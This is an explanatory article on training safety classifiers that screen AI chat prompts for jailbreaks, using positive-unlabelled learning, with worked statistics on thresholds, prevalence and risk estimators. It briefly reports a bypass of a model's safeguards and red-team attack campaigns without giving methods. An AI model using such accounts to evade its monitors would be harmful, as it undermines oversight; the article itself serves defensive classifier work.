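# Training safety classifiers from few confirmed malicious examples and mostly unlabelled data

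## What is a safety classifier, and why are confirmed malicious examples so few?

A safety classifier, also called a detector, is a model that scores an input to an AI system, or an output from it, as malicious or benign. Companies that run chat services on large language models use these classifiers to screen for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the main model produces what its makers trained it to refuse. Refusal training has never stopped every jailbreak, so the classifier is a second barrier.

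The standard way to train a classifier requires many examples of each class, with labels that people have checked, but developers of safety classifiers seldom have such data. They usually have a few confirmed positives (inputs that someone has checked and labelled malicious), a very large unlabelled pool of logged prompts that nobody has read, and no verified set of benign prompts. Medical records have the same gap, since they list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed in a patient and rarely the ones the patient is free of. Machine-learning researchers have studied such data since the early 2000s under the name positive-unlabelled (PU) learning.

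### From a score to a decision

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a chat service that screens every prompt. Separate AI systems run alongside the model, and when one detects a request in a restricted area, such as offensive hacking or biology, a less capable model answers instead.

The classifier gives each input a score, such as 0.83, which is higher for inputs that look more like attacks. If a prompt scores above a set threshold, the service blocks it, reroutes it or passes it on for a closer look. Otherwise, the main model answers as usual. Developers commonly set the threshold by scoring a set of benign prompts, deciding what share of false alarms is tolerable, and choosing the score that only that share exceeds. With 1,000 benign prompts and a tolerance of 1%, ten of them score above the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026)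 describes this procedure formally.

How low to set a classifier's threshold depends on what happens to the requests it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic. A classifier that needs very little compute screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra compute, so that threshold can be loose. The two classifiers' combined score then determines whether the system refuses, and at this stage it flags 0.05% of queries. Anthropic accepted far more false alarms with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which reduces missed attacks but blocks a good deal of harmless work.

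### Recall, false alarms and precision

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts and 1,000 of them are malicious. The prevalence, written π, is the share of all inputs that are malicious, here 0.1%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags; at 95% recall it flags 950 of the 1,000. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Even at a rate of 1%, it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts.

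Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. Here that is 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves 999 false alarms and brings precision to about 49%. With r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Prevalence does much of the work in this formula, as the following values show for a detector with 95% recall.

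| Prevalence | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

The first row shows a developer's results on a test set that is half attacks. The detector is the same in every row, and only the traffic differs. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medicine, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a disease affects one person in 10,000.

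Research papers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It is the probability that a random malicious input scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can be misleading. A detector that ranks 99% of benign prompts below every attack and the remaining 1% above every attack has an AUROC of 0.99. In the example above, though, its 9,990 highest-scoring prompts would all be harmless, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it would find no attacks.

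That case is contrived, but Tehabsim and colleagues found milder versions in practice. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four models and twelve families of jailbreak. Some detectors had a high AUROC but low recall on a particular family at a strict threshold. The researchers recommend reporting recall for each family at a stated low false positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement.

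### Why so few attacks carry a label

Attacks are rare, though it is hard to tell from published figures how rare. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic in December 2025 and measured a flag rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first version of the same defence. A flag rate equals πr + (1 − π)f, where π is the prevalence of attacks, r is the share of attacks flagged and f is the false positive rate. It limits how high the false positive rate can be, but it cannot give the prevalence because it does not count attacks that the classifier misses. The 0.05% figure also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

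Fable 5's classifiers, which cover much more ground and have that generous margin for error, triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026, and biology-related flags fell by about 85% in testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Because the company had changed what it blocks, the drop isn't evidence about the number of attackers. OpenAI has estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking, while warning that such estimates may change materially. Those messages aren't attacks, but the estimates give a sense of scale for rare events in chat traffic. The 0.1% in the example is only a plausible round number.

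Finding attacks to confirm takes a long time because they are rare. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, a reviewer reading prompts at random must read a thousand, on average, to find one. Collecting 1,000 confirmed attacks would mean reading a million prompts, which at a minute each is more than 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers can go much faster by reading only prompts that an existing detector has flagged, but then they confirm only the kinds of attack it already finds.

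Even someone who reads a prompt may be unable to tell whether it is malicious. Anthropic sorts the uses that its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and the hard cases fall in the middle. Writing code that exploits a software flaw can be a crime or a paid security assessment, depending on who is asking and under what authorisation, and the prompt may include neither detail. Experts disagree even when they have clear instructions and can read the whole exchange. When OpenAI had clinicians rate its model's answers in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable, their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%.

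According to Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards, sophisticated actors exploit the ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so clumsy attempts are probably over-represented among confirmed malicious examples.

Labelled examples also go out of date. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for models that take both images and text, using unlabelled prompts partly because curated collections need continual updating as attack strategies and the models themselves change. In June 2026, days after Fable 5's release, a report from Amazon researchers described a way around its safeguards that any attack examples Anthropic already had were not enough to stop. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding.

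Privacy also limits labelling. Logged prompts are other people's conversations, and a company that takes this seriously restricts who may read them and for how long. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days, logs all human access to it, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. Under rules like these, most prompts will be deleted before anyone has looked at them.

### Where the confirmed examples come from

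Some confirmed malicious examples come from outside reports, such as the Amazon finding. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws to companies. These reports are usually well documented, but there are never many of them.

Red teams, people whom a company recruits to attack its own system, produce many more malicious examples. The testers of Cunningham and colleagues' final system made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. Nearly everything a red team types is intended as an attack, so it needs little checking. Successful attacks are scarce, though, and those 198,000 attempts yielded only one that the researchers rated high-risk. The testers were also working through a short list of set questions for a reward, unlike attackers in live traffic.

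Companies also confirm cases when they investigate incidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it distinguishes from typical misuse. Suspected cases can far outnumber usable labels. Anthropic's transparency page reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for breaches of its terms of every kind, including use from unsupported countries, and reversed 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals. Its study of how attackers used its models for hacking over the year to March 2026 covered only 832 accounts, a subset chosen because the company knew enough about what those users had done.

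Teams without a red team or an investigations unit turn to public collections of jailbreaks. These are free, but they can contain fewer distinct examples than their size suggests. A classifier learns little more from hundreds of near-copies than from one, even though each copy counts as a confirmed positive. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the texts in one widely available family all carried the same underlying request and varied mainly in a string of characters at the end. They therefore also tested on a second set, built in the same way from 850 distinct requests, to see whether detection still worked when the request changed.

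### The notation of positive-unlabelled learning

Cybersecurity researchers have tried positive-unlabelled (PU) learning on phishing emails, malicious web addresses and compromised machines. In each case, known attacks are few and nobody has confirmed that the rest are harmless. In *Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU) Learning in Cybersecurity*, Dilworth and Gudla (2024) still judged the method underexplored in cybersecurity. The definitions here follow the standard formal survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020).

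Each example has an input x (or the features that represent it), a true label y, and a confirmation flag s. The label y is 1 if the example is malicious and 0 if it is benign. The flag s is 1 if someone has confirmed the example as malicious and 0 otherwise. The developer sees x and s but never sees y directly. Confirmation is assumed to be reliable, so s = 1 implies y = 1, but an example with s = 0 may be malicious or benign. A malicious example with s = 0 is called a hidden positive.

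The prevalence, π = Pr(y = 1), is the share of all inputs that are malicious. The statistical literature calls it the class prior, and Bekker and Davis write it as α. The label frequency, c = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1), is the share of malicious inputs that someone has confirmed. If reviewers have confirmed 50 of the 1,000 attacks in the example, c is 5% and 950 attacks remain unlabelled. Since every confirmed example is malicious, Pr(s = 1) = πc. Pr(s = 1) can be found by counting the confirmed examples (50 in a million), so knowing either π or c gives the other.

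That last relation holds only when the confirmed and unlabelled examples come from a single sample, such as a batch of logs that reviewers have partly labelled. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario. In the example, it leaves 999,950 unlabelled prompts, of which 950 are malicious. The malicious share of these prompts is slightly below π because reviewers have removed the attacks they confirmed. If they had found half of the attacks, the share would be about half of π.

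Very often the attacks come from a public collection or a red team instead, and the traffic comes separately from the logs. Bekker and Davis call this the case-control scenario. The unlabelled pool is now an untouched sample of traffic with a malicious share of exactly π, and c loses its natural meaning because it depends on how many attacks the developer collected. Suppose a developer adds 20,000 public attacks to the million logged prompts. The combined data contain 21,000 malicious examples, and 20,000 of them have labels, so c is 95% even though nobody has found an attack in the service's own traffic. With 50 public attacks, c would be just under 5%. Most training methods work in both settings, but the formulas differ, and software written for one will give wrong probabilities in the other without warning.

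The two-draw setting also requires the downloaded attacks to come from the same population as the attacks hidden in the logs. This condition fails if the downloads include a public family of jailbreaks that nobody uses against this service.

### What a missing label can mean

A prompt without a label is either benign, or malicious and never confirmed. More data of the same kind will not separate these two explanations, for a reason that fits on one line. Write e(x) for the propensity, the probability that a malicious input x gets confirmed. Then

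Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x).

The data can reveal only the left-hand side, which is a product of two unknowns. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 prompts of one recognisable kind, such as requests framed as fiction, and reviewers have confirmed 50 of them as attacks. Those 50 could be the only attacks, or all 10,000 could be attacks, of which the reviewers caught one in 200. The logs would look the same in either case and in every case in between. Collecting ten times as many prompts, with ten times as many confirmations, would not help tell these cases apart.

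Settling this requires information from outside the data, such as an assumption about the labelling, about how the two classes are distributed, or about both. The most common assumption, *selected completely at random*, is that every malicious input had the same chance of being confirmed, whatever it looked like, so e(x) equals the constant c everywhere.

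## What happens if every unlabelled input is treated as benign?

The simplest way to train on such data is to label the confirmed positives malicious and everything else benign, then fit an ordinary two-class classifier. This assumes that the unlabelled pool contains no attacks. Bekker and Davis point out that this assumption is obviously false, and that practitioners often make it anyway because standard software then works unchanged. The results are better than one might expect, as long as the *selected completely at random* (SCAR) assumption holds.

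### What the classifier learns

A classifier fitted to these labels estimates the probability that someone has confirmed an input as malicious, Pr(s = 1 | x), but the developer wants the probability that the input is malicious, Pr(y = 1 | x). Elkan and Noto (2008) showed in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that under SCAR the two differ only by a constant factor.

1. Reviewers confirm only malicious inputs, so "confirmed" means the same as "malicious and confirmed": Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 and s = 1 | x).
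2. The probability that both hold is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first: Pr(y = 1 | x) · Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x).
3. Under SCAR the second factor is the constant c. Therefore

Pr(s = 1 | x) = c · Pr(y = 1 | x).

Multiplying by a constant does not change the order, so the classifier ranks inputs correctly, but its scores are too low and cannot exceed c. If reviewers confirm some kinds of attack more readily than others, c varies with x and the ranking is wrong too.

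If reviewers have confirmed 100 of the 1,000 malicious prompts in the service's million, then c = 0.1, and a prompt that scores 0.08 has an 80% chance of being malicious. No score can exceed 0.1, so the detector flags nothing at the usual threshold of 0.5. A developer who tests it at that threshold may conclude that training has failed, when the threshold should have been 0.05.

Treating every unlabelled prompt as benign mislabels 900 of the 999,900 prompts in the pool, or 0.09%. These few errors matter because a classifier's score for a prompt depends on the labels of similar prompts, and among the attacks the wrong labels outnumber the right ones nine to one. Collecting more benign traffic would not change that ratio.

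The factor c applies when reviewers found the confirmed attacks in the same logs that make up the pool. When the attacks come from elsewhere, the ranking still holds, because the more common an input is among attacks relative to benign traffic, the more common it is among attacks relative to the pool (Mordelet and Vert, 2010, *A bagging SVM to learn from positive and unlabeled examples*). The scores, however, can be too high. In the earlier case of 20,000 public attacks added to a million logged prompts, a kind of prompt that appears equally often in both sets scores 0.5. The public set has 20 times as many attacks as the logs, so for every 20 such prompts in the public set, the logs contain one attack and 19 benign prompts. A prompt with this score therefore has a 5% chance of being malicious in real traffic. Dividing 0.5 by c, which is 95% in the combined data, gives 52.5%. That is the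 malicious share of such prompts in the developer's mixture, not in live traffic.

The two settings are often confused. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and Li (2025) built the first systematic benchmark of positive-unlabelled learning methods and found that the usual tests heavily favour the single-sample setting and don't account for the difference between the two.

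### One-sided label noise

Label noise means that some training labels are wrong. Here it affects only the malicious inputs, 90% of which are labelled benign. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) examines which performance measures rank classifiers in the same order under this kind of noise as they would with correct labels. With such a measure, the detector that scores best on the noisy labels would also score best on the correct ones.

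AUROC is one. Draw a confirmed attack and a prompt from the pool at random, and write β for the malicious share of the pool. With probability 1 − β the pool prompt is benign, and the attack scores higher with probability A, the true AUROC. With probability β the pool prompt is itself an attack. Under SCAR the two then come from the same population, so each is equally likely to score higher. Hence

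measured AUROC = (1 − β) · A + β/2.

If a fifth of the pool is malicious, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 have measured AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.82. Both are underestimates, but the better detector still scores higher. If 0.09% of the pool is malicious, as in the example, a true AUROC of 0.99 is measured as 0.9896, a negligible difference.

Balanced error, the average of the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed, follows the same formula. Menon and colleagues proved that it is essentially the only measure of its type that has this immunity whatever the amount of label noise. For other measures, the developer has to know something about the noise or the prevalence of attacks to find the right threshold.

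Balanced error is a poor fit for a safety classifier. It weighs the two error rates equally no matter how rare attacks are, so the threshold that minimizes it flags every input that is more likely than average to be malicious. If 0.1% of inputs are malicious, that includes a prompt with a 0.2% chance of being malicious.

Treating the whole pool as benign also inflates the measured false positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and recall is 95%. The detector flags 999 benign prompts in the pool and 855 of the 900 hidden attacks. Counting all of these as false alarms gives a rate of 0.185%, nearly double the true one. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) explains that training on confirmed examples against unlabelled ones gives an optimal classifier under mild conditions, but biased estimates of its performance. Comparisons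 between detectors at equal recall remain fair, because the hidden attacks add the same 855 alarms to each detector's count.

So a team that only wants to hand reviewers the 1,000 most suspicious prompts each day can often stop here, because it needs only the order of the scores, not an estimate of c or π.

### Repairs that keep the simple set-up

A team can divide each score by c to get probabilities, or leave the scores alone and multiply the threshold by c. Elkan and Noto estimated c by averaging the classifier's scores over confirmed positives held out from training.

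They tested the method on 2,453 protein records from a specialised database, with 4,906 records from a general database as the pool. They had already found 348 positives in the pool by hand. The classifier's F score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.947 with every label correct and 0.931 with the pool labelled negative and the scores divided by c. They also tried training a second time with each pool record entered twice, once as positive, weighted by its estimated chance of being positive, and once as negative with the remaining weight. This raised the F score to 0.942. In the chat example, a pool prompt that scores 0.08 would count as 78% malicious and 22% benign. (The figure is slightly below the 80% that dividing by c gives, because reviewers had a chance to confirm the prompt and did not.) The test was fairly easy, however, because most positives were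 already labelled (c was about 0.88).

Dividing the classifier's score by a small c magnifies its errors. At c = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the score becomes an error of 0.1 in the probability, and a score of 0.12 becomes a probability of 120%. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, caution that the method works only with well-calibrated models, whose scores match the observed frequencies. Logistic regression is usually well calibrated. Support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, need an extra step to convert their scores into probabilities.

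When SCAR does hold, the rescaled naive classifier is often at least as accurate as a method designed for unequal labelling chances. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) compared the two on data where every positive had a 50% chance of being labelled. The rescaled naive classifier was more accurate on four of seven data sets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on two, and it trained about 3 to 14 times faster.

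**Heavier weights on the confirmed positives.** Confirmed labels are certain, while benign labels are guesses, so it makes sense to penalise mistakes on the confirmed examples more. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2003), in *Building Text Classifiers Using Positive and Unlabeled Examples*, did this with a biased SVM, which replaces the ordinary SVM's single penalty for training errors with a large one, C₊, for confirmed positives and a small one, C₋, for the unlabelled pool. They tested it on newsgroup posts, treating one newsgroup at a time as the positive class and labelling 30% of its training posts. The biased SVM reached an average F score of 0.742, against 0.689 for the best earlier method and 0.792 for an SVM given every correct label. An ordinary SVM trained with the pool as negative did so poorly that they left its results out.

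The method doesn't specify values for the two penalties, so the developer has to search for them. In Elkan and Noto's comparison, the search took 621 training runs while the naive method took one, and the resulting F score of 0.928 was no better.

Lee and Liu (2003) derived the weights instead in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*. They weight each confirmed positive by the unlabelled share of the data and each pool input by the labelled share, so the confirmed positives and the pool have equal total weight. In the chat example, a confirmed attack gets a weight of 0.9999 and a pool prompt gets 0.0001. The 100 confirmed attacks then have a total weight of about 100 and the 900 hidden ones only 0.09, so a clear attack scores close to 1 and a threshold of 0.5 catches it.

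The weighting causes false alarms on prompts that are not clear attacks. According to the survey by Bekker and Davis, it amounts to flagging any prompt whose chance of being malicious exceeds a set level, which here is the prevalence. Suppose 10,000 prompts of one kind include 100 attacks, ten of them confirmed. If the confirmed attacks have about 10 times the total weight of the unlabelled prompts, the classifier gives every prompt of this kind a score of 0.91, and 99% of the alarms on them are false. The developer still has to choose the threshold another way, such as by limiting the share of traffic flagged.

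Lee and Liu also found that balanced error has limits. They compared two criteria for choosing how strongly to regularize their classifier, neither of which needs labelled negatives. One was balanced error on the noisy labels. The other was recall squared divided by the share of all inputs flagged, which is large only when precision and recall are both large. On newsgroup posts with 30% of the positives hidden, the second criterion led to an average F score of 0.754, compared with 0.646 for balanced error. With 70% hidden, the scores were 0.659 and 0.619.

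**Training on many small samples of the pool.** Mordelet and Vert's bagging method draws a small random sample from the unlabelled pool, trains a classifier to distinguish the confirmed positives from that sample, repeats this many times and averages the scores. By chance, some samples contain fewer hidden positives than others. In a simulation with a pool that was 20% positive, samples of ten ranged from 0% to 50% positive, and those with fewer positives tended to yield better classifiers.

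Chat traffic is much cleaner than that. A random sample of 100 prompts from the example pool has a 91% chance of containing no hidden attack, so most of the classifiers would train on correct labels. But 35 samples of 100 cover at most 3,500 of a million prompts, so they will miss most of the rare benign prompts that look like attacks, which cause most false alarms at a strict threshold. Larger samples would include more of these prompts, but also a few hidden attacks.

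Bagging's advantage on real data was mostly speed. In one newsgroup test with ten confirmed positives, bagging took 13 seconds and reached an AUROC of 0.921, while the biased SVM took 227 seconds and reached 0.932. Mordelet and Vert found that the sample size had little effect and suggest matching it to the number of confirmed positives.

### When the model memorises the wrong labels

All of these methods leave the wrong labels in place and rely on the classifier to average over similar inputs. A linear classifier with a modest number of features can do little else. A large neural network can instead memorize each training input and score every hidden positive as benign, matching its label. Nine in ten of the attacks in its training data are labelled benign, so a new attack will usually most resemble one of those and score as benign.

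Networks take time to learn the wrong labels. *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2019) builds on the finding that they learn frequent patterns first and irregular ones later. In *Beyond Myopia* (2023), Wang, Wan and colleagues treated all unlabelled images as negative and trained on batches with equal numbers of confirmed positives and unlabelled images. Early in training, the network matched or beat the best specialised methods. The scores of the hidden positives rose at first, then fell or wavered, and accuracy dropped quickly.

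Stopping training early would solve the problem if the developer knew when to stop. On a credit-card data set with 5% positives, the best stopping point gave 88% recall on the pool, but Wang, Wan and colleagues could find it only by looking at the true labels. When they used only confirmed positives to choose the point, recall was 61%. These pools held far more positives than chat traffic does, so the size of the loss in recall may not carry over, but a network that can memorise its training labels will easily memorise 900 wrong ones. Wang, Wu and Li found that many published methods avoid this difficulty by tuning on a validation set that includes labelled negatives, which a developer in this position does not have. Corrected risk estimators deal with the wrong labels more directly by changing the training objective to cancel the expected effect of the hidden positives.

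Memorisation is most harmful when the aim is to find attacks in the pool itself, because the classifier has learned to label those attacks benign. Mordelet and Vert address this by scoring each pool input using only the classifiers whose training samples did not include it. This works with any model but requires training several classifiers.

None of this helps much when there are only a handful of confirmed positives. If there are five, each carries a fifth of the weight on the malicious side, and one odd example can move the boundary a long way. Mordelet and Vert found mixed evidence on whether the unlabelled pool is worth using with so few positives. On newsgroup posts, a method that learned only from the positives did slightly better when there were fewer than ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. In predicting which genes a regulator controls, where some regulators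 had as few as eight known genes, all the methods that used the pool did significantly better.

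## How can training correct for the malicious inputs hidden in the unlabelled data?

A corrected risk estimator calculates how much the wrong labels on hidden attacks add to the training loss and subtracts it. The developer does not have to find the hidden attacks, but does need an estimate of the prevalence π and a set of confirmed attacks that are typical of the hidden ones.

### Subtracting the hidden attacks

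Training software computes a loss for each example, which is larger the further the score is from the label, and adjusts the classifier to reduce the average loss. Statisticians call the average loss over all the inputs a classifier will meet its risk. The risk has an attack part and a benign part:

risk = π · (average loss on malicious inputs) + (1 − π) · (average loss on benign inputs).

The developer can estimate the attack part from the confirmed positives, but has no verified benign prompts from which to measure the benign part directly. *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) showed how to estimate the benign part from the unlabelled pool. Here p(x) is how common an input x is in all traffic, p₊(x) is how common it is among attacks, and p₋(x) is how common it is among benign inputs.

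1. Traffic is a mixture of attacks and benign inputs: p(x) = π·p₊(x) + (1 − π)·p₋(x).
2. Moving the attacks to the other side gives (1 − π)·p₋(x) = p(x) − π·p₊(x).
3. Multiply both sides by the loss for treating x as benign and add up over all x. The left-hand side becomes the benign part of the risk, so

benign part = (average loss on the pool, counted as benign) − π · (average loss on confirmed positives, counted as benign).

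Treating the unlabelled data as benign penalises the classifier for every hidden attack it flags. Subtracting an estimate of that penalty, computed from the confirmed positives, corrects for this. Under SCAR, the resulting risk estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples of data equals the true risk.

Suppose that π is 1% and that the classifier flags 90% of the confirmed positives and 2% of the pool. With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, treating the whole pool as benign gives a loss of 0.020. Hidden attacks account for 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 of that, which leaves 0.011 for benign inputs. Dividing 0.011 by the 99% of traffic that is benign gives a false positive rate of about 1.1%. Missed attacks add 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the 0.011, so the total risk is 0.012.

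With this loss the formula simplifies to

risk = 2π · (share of attacks missed) + (share of the pool flagged) − π,

which again gives 0.002 + 0.020 − 0.010 = 0.012. The final π is a constant, so a developer can minimise the risk with ordinary software by training confirmed positives against the pool, with a total weight of 2π on the positives and 1 on the pool. These weights lead the classifier to flag a prompt when it is more likely than not to be malicious. Lee and Liu's weights set a far lower bar.

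The mistake-counting loss jumps from 0 to 1, so software cannot minimise it by small adjustments and needs a smoother substitute. Support vector machines usually use the hinge loss, but it breaks the simplified formula because it penalises the classifier for scoring an attack very highly. du Plessis and colleagues proved that the formula works if the loss for calling an input malicious and the loss for calling it benign always add up to 1. Unlike the hinge loss, the ramp loss meets this condition because it has a ceiling. When they separated handwritten zeros from sevens with 90% positives in the pool, the classifier trained with the ramp loss misclassified 1.78% of images. The one trained with the hinge loss labelled every image positive and misclassified 9.92%. With 20% positives, the error rates were 1.89% for the ramp loss and 3.55% for the hinge loss.

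A loss with a ceiling is slow to optimise. The group's follow-up, *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), uses one loss for the confirmed positives and another for the unlabelled pool, which gave about the same accuracy with much less computation. This version works with the logistic loss, which is standard for neural networks. A confirmed attack appears in the risk twice, once as malicious and once, with a minus sign, as benign. With the logistic loss, the two terms add up to minus the classifier's raw output for that attack, so the estimated risk falls without limit as that output rises.

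All of this assumes the pool is an untouched sample of traffic. If the confirmed attacks were taken out of the same logs, weighting the subtracted loss by the full π removes too much. Wang and colleagues, in their benchmark, derived a corrected formula that multiplies the pool's loss by 1 − cπ and the subtracted loss by (1 − c)π, where c is the label frequency. A developer can get the same effect by putting the confirmed attacks back into the pool when computing its loss.

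### When the estimated risk falls below zero

Now suppose the same classifier still flags 90% of the confirmed positives but only 0.5% of the pool. The estimate of the benign part is 0.005 − 0.009 = −0.004. The true value cannot be negative, because a classifier cannot raise fewer than zero false alarms. If 1% of the pool is malicious and the classifier catches 90% of those inputs, it must flag at least 0.9% of the pool.

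The estimate of π may be too high, the confirmed attacks may be easier to recognise than the hidden ones, or, in a small sample, the result may be chance. With a large neural network, though, the most likely cause is that it has memorised the confirmed attacks. In that case, the 90% does not measure its recall on attacks it has never seen. Training encourages memorisation because scoring the confirmed attacks higher and the whole unlabelled pool lower keeps reducing the estimated risk.

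Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with even digits as the positive class. They trained on 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images, and compared the result with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 100 even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. With a linear model, the unbiased estimator did better than the ordinary classifier. They then used a neural network that was small but still had over 500 times as many parameters as there were labelled images. The unbiased estimator's training risk fell below zero, and its risk on new images was lower than the ordinary classifier's early in training but higher by the end.

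Their remedy is to stop the benign part from counting as less than zero:

non-negative risk = attack part + max(0, benign part).

They minimise this risk on small batches of data, as is usual for neural networks:

1. Draw a batch of confirmed positives and pool inputs, and compute the benign part on it.
2. If the benign part is above −β, where β is a small tolerance, adjust the network to reduce the whole estimated risk, as usual.
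3. If it is below −β, adjust the network in the direction that raises the benign part. The size of this step is the normal one multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

The third step partly undoes the memorisation instead of just ignoring an overfitted batch. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 throughout. On MNIST, the training risk now levelled off, and the network ended with a lower risk on new images than with either of the other two methods.

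Larger tests used 1,000 positives, deeper networks and four data sets. The non-negative estimator beat ordinary training with a few hundred labelled negatives on three of them. The two methods performed about equally on the fourth, a set of newsgroup posts and the only text data. Positives made up 40% to 50% of every data set.

Replacing negative values with zero makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) criticises the cut-off and replaces it with a stabilised surrogate for the risk that also tolerates moderate errors in π.

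Rare attacks cause a further problem that these tests could not reveal. With a prevalence of 0.1% and batches of 1,000 pool prompts, a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about two prompts per batch on average, but none in one batch out of seven. The benign part of that batch is −0.00095 by chance, and with β = 0 the training software would correct for overfitting that has not happened. Larger batches or a small positive β would avoid most of these false corrections.

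### What a wrong estimate of π does

The classifier's developer has to supply π, usually from a separate estimation method. If the supplied value is π̂ and the true one is π, du Plessis and colleagues showed that training minimises

(2π̂ − π) · (share of attacks missed) + (1 − π) · (false positive rate),

plus a constant. With a true prevalence of 0.1% and an estimate of 0.2%, a missed attack counts three times as much as it should. With an estimate of 0.05% or lower, missed attacks cost nothing, and the best classifier by this measure flags no prompts at all. An estimate that is off by a twentieth of a percentage point can therefore be ruinous when attacks are this rare. When positives are common, an error of that size makes hardly any difference.

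A wrong π̂ mostly harms the choice of threshold. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the logistic version scores each prompt as π̂·p₊(x)/p(x), so a wrong π̂ multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. The naive classifier gives the same order, so in this ideal case the correction improves only the probabilities. Any improvement in ranking has to come from how the correction behaves with limited data, above all its resistance to memorisation.

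Kiryo and colleagues tried values of π̂ from 20% too low to 20% too high. On MNIST, underestimates hurt more than overestimates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the highest value worked best. They attribute this to a larger π̂ making the benign part turn negative sooner, which triggers the guard against overfitting more often.

### How much the unlabelled pool is worth

It may seem that a classifier trained without any labelled negatives must be worse than one that has them. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, found that this depends on the amounts of data. They compared upper bounds on the estimation error, which is the gap in risk between the trained classifier and the best one that the same type of model could achieve. With n₊ confirmed positives, n₋ labelled negatives and nᵤ unlabelled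 inputs, the bounds are proportional to

- π/√n₊ + (1 − π)/√n₋ for ordinary training, and
- 2π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ for positive-unlabelled training.

Positive-unlabelled learning therefore has the tighter bound when

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋.

The confirmed positives count double in the second bound because they also help estimate the benign part. Niu and colleagues assumed that π is known, that the confirmed positives are a random sample of all positives, and that the model has limited complexity. In tests on nine benchmark data sets, with 25 positives, 5 negatives and up to 300 unlabelled examples, the condition predicted well which method made fewer errors.

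The condition looks very favourable for safety classifiers. With a prevalence of 0.1%, 50 confirmed attacks and a million unlabelled prompts, its left-hand side is 0.00114, so a developer would need about 770,000 verified benign prompts for ordinary training to have the tighter bound.

But the bound gives almost no information about recall. A detector that flags nothing has a risk of only 0.001, since it is wrong about one input in a thousand. At 95% confidence, Niu and colleagues' bound multiplies the sum 2π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ by at least 3, which here allows an excess risk of about 0.004, so the detector that flags nothing easily meets the guarantee. Even with a hundred million unlabelled prompts, the allowed excess risk is still about 0.0011, because there are only 50 confirmed attacks.

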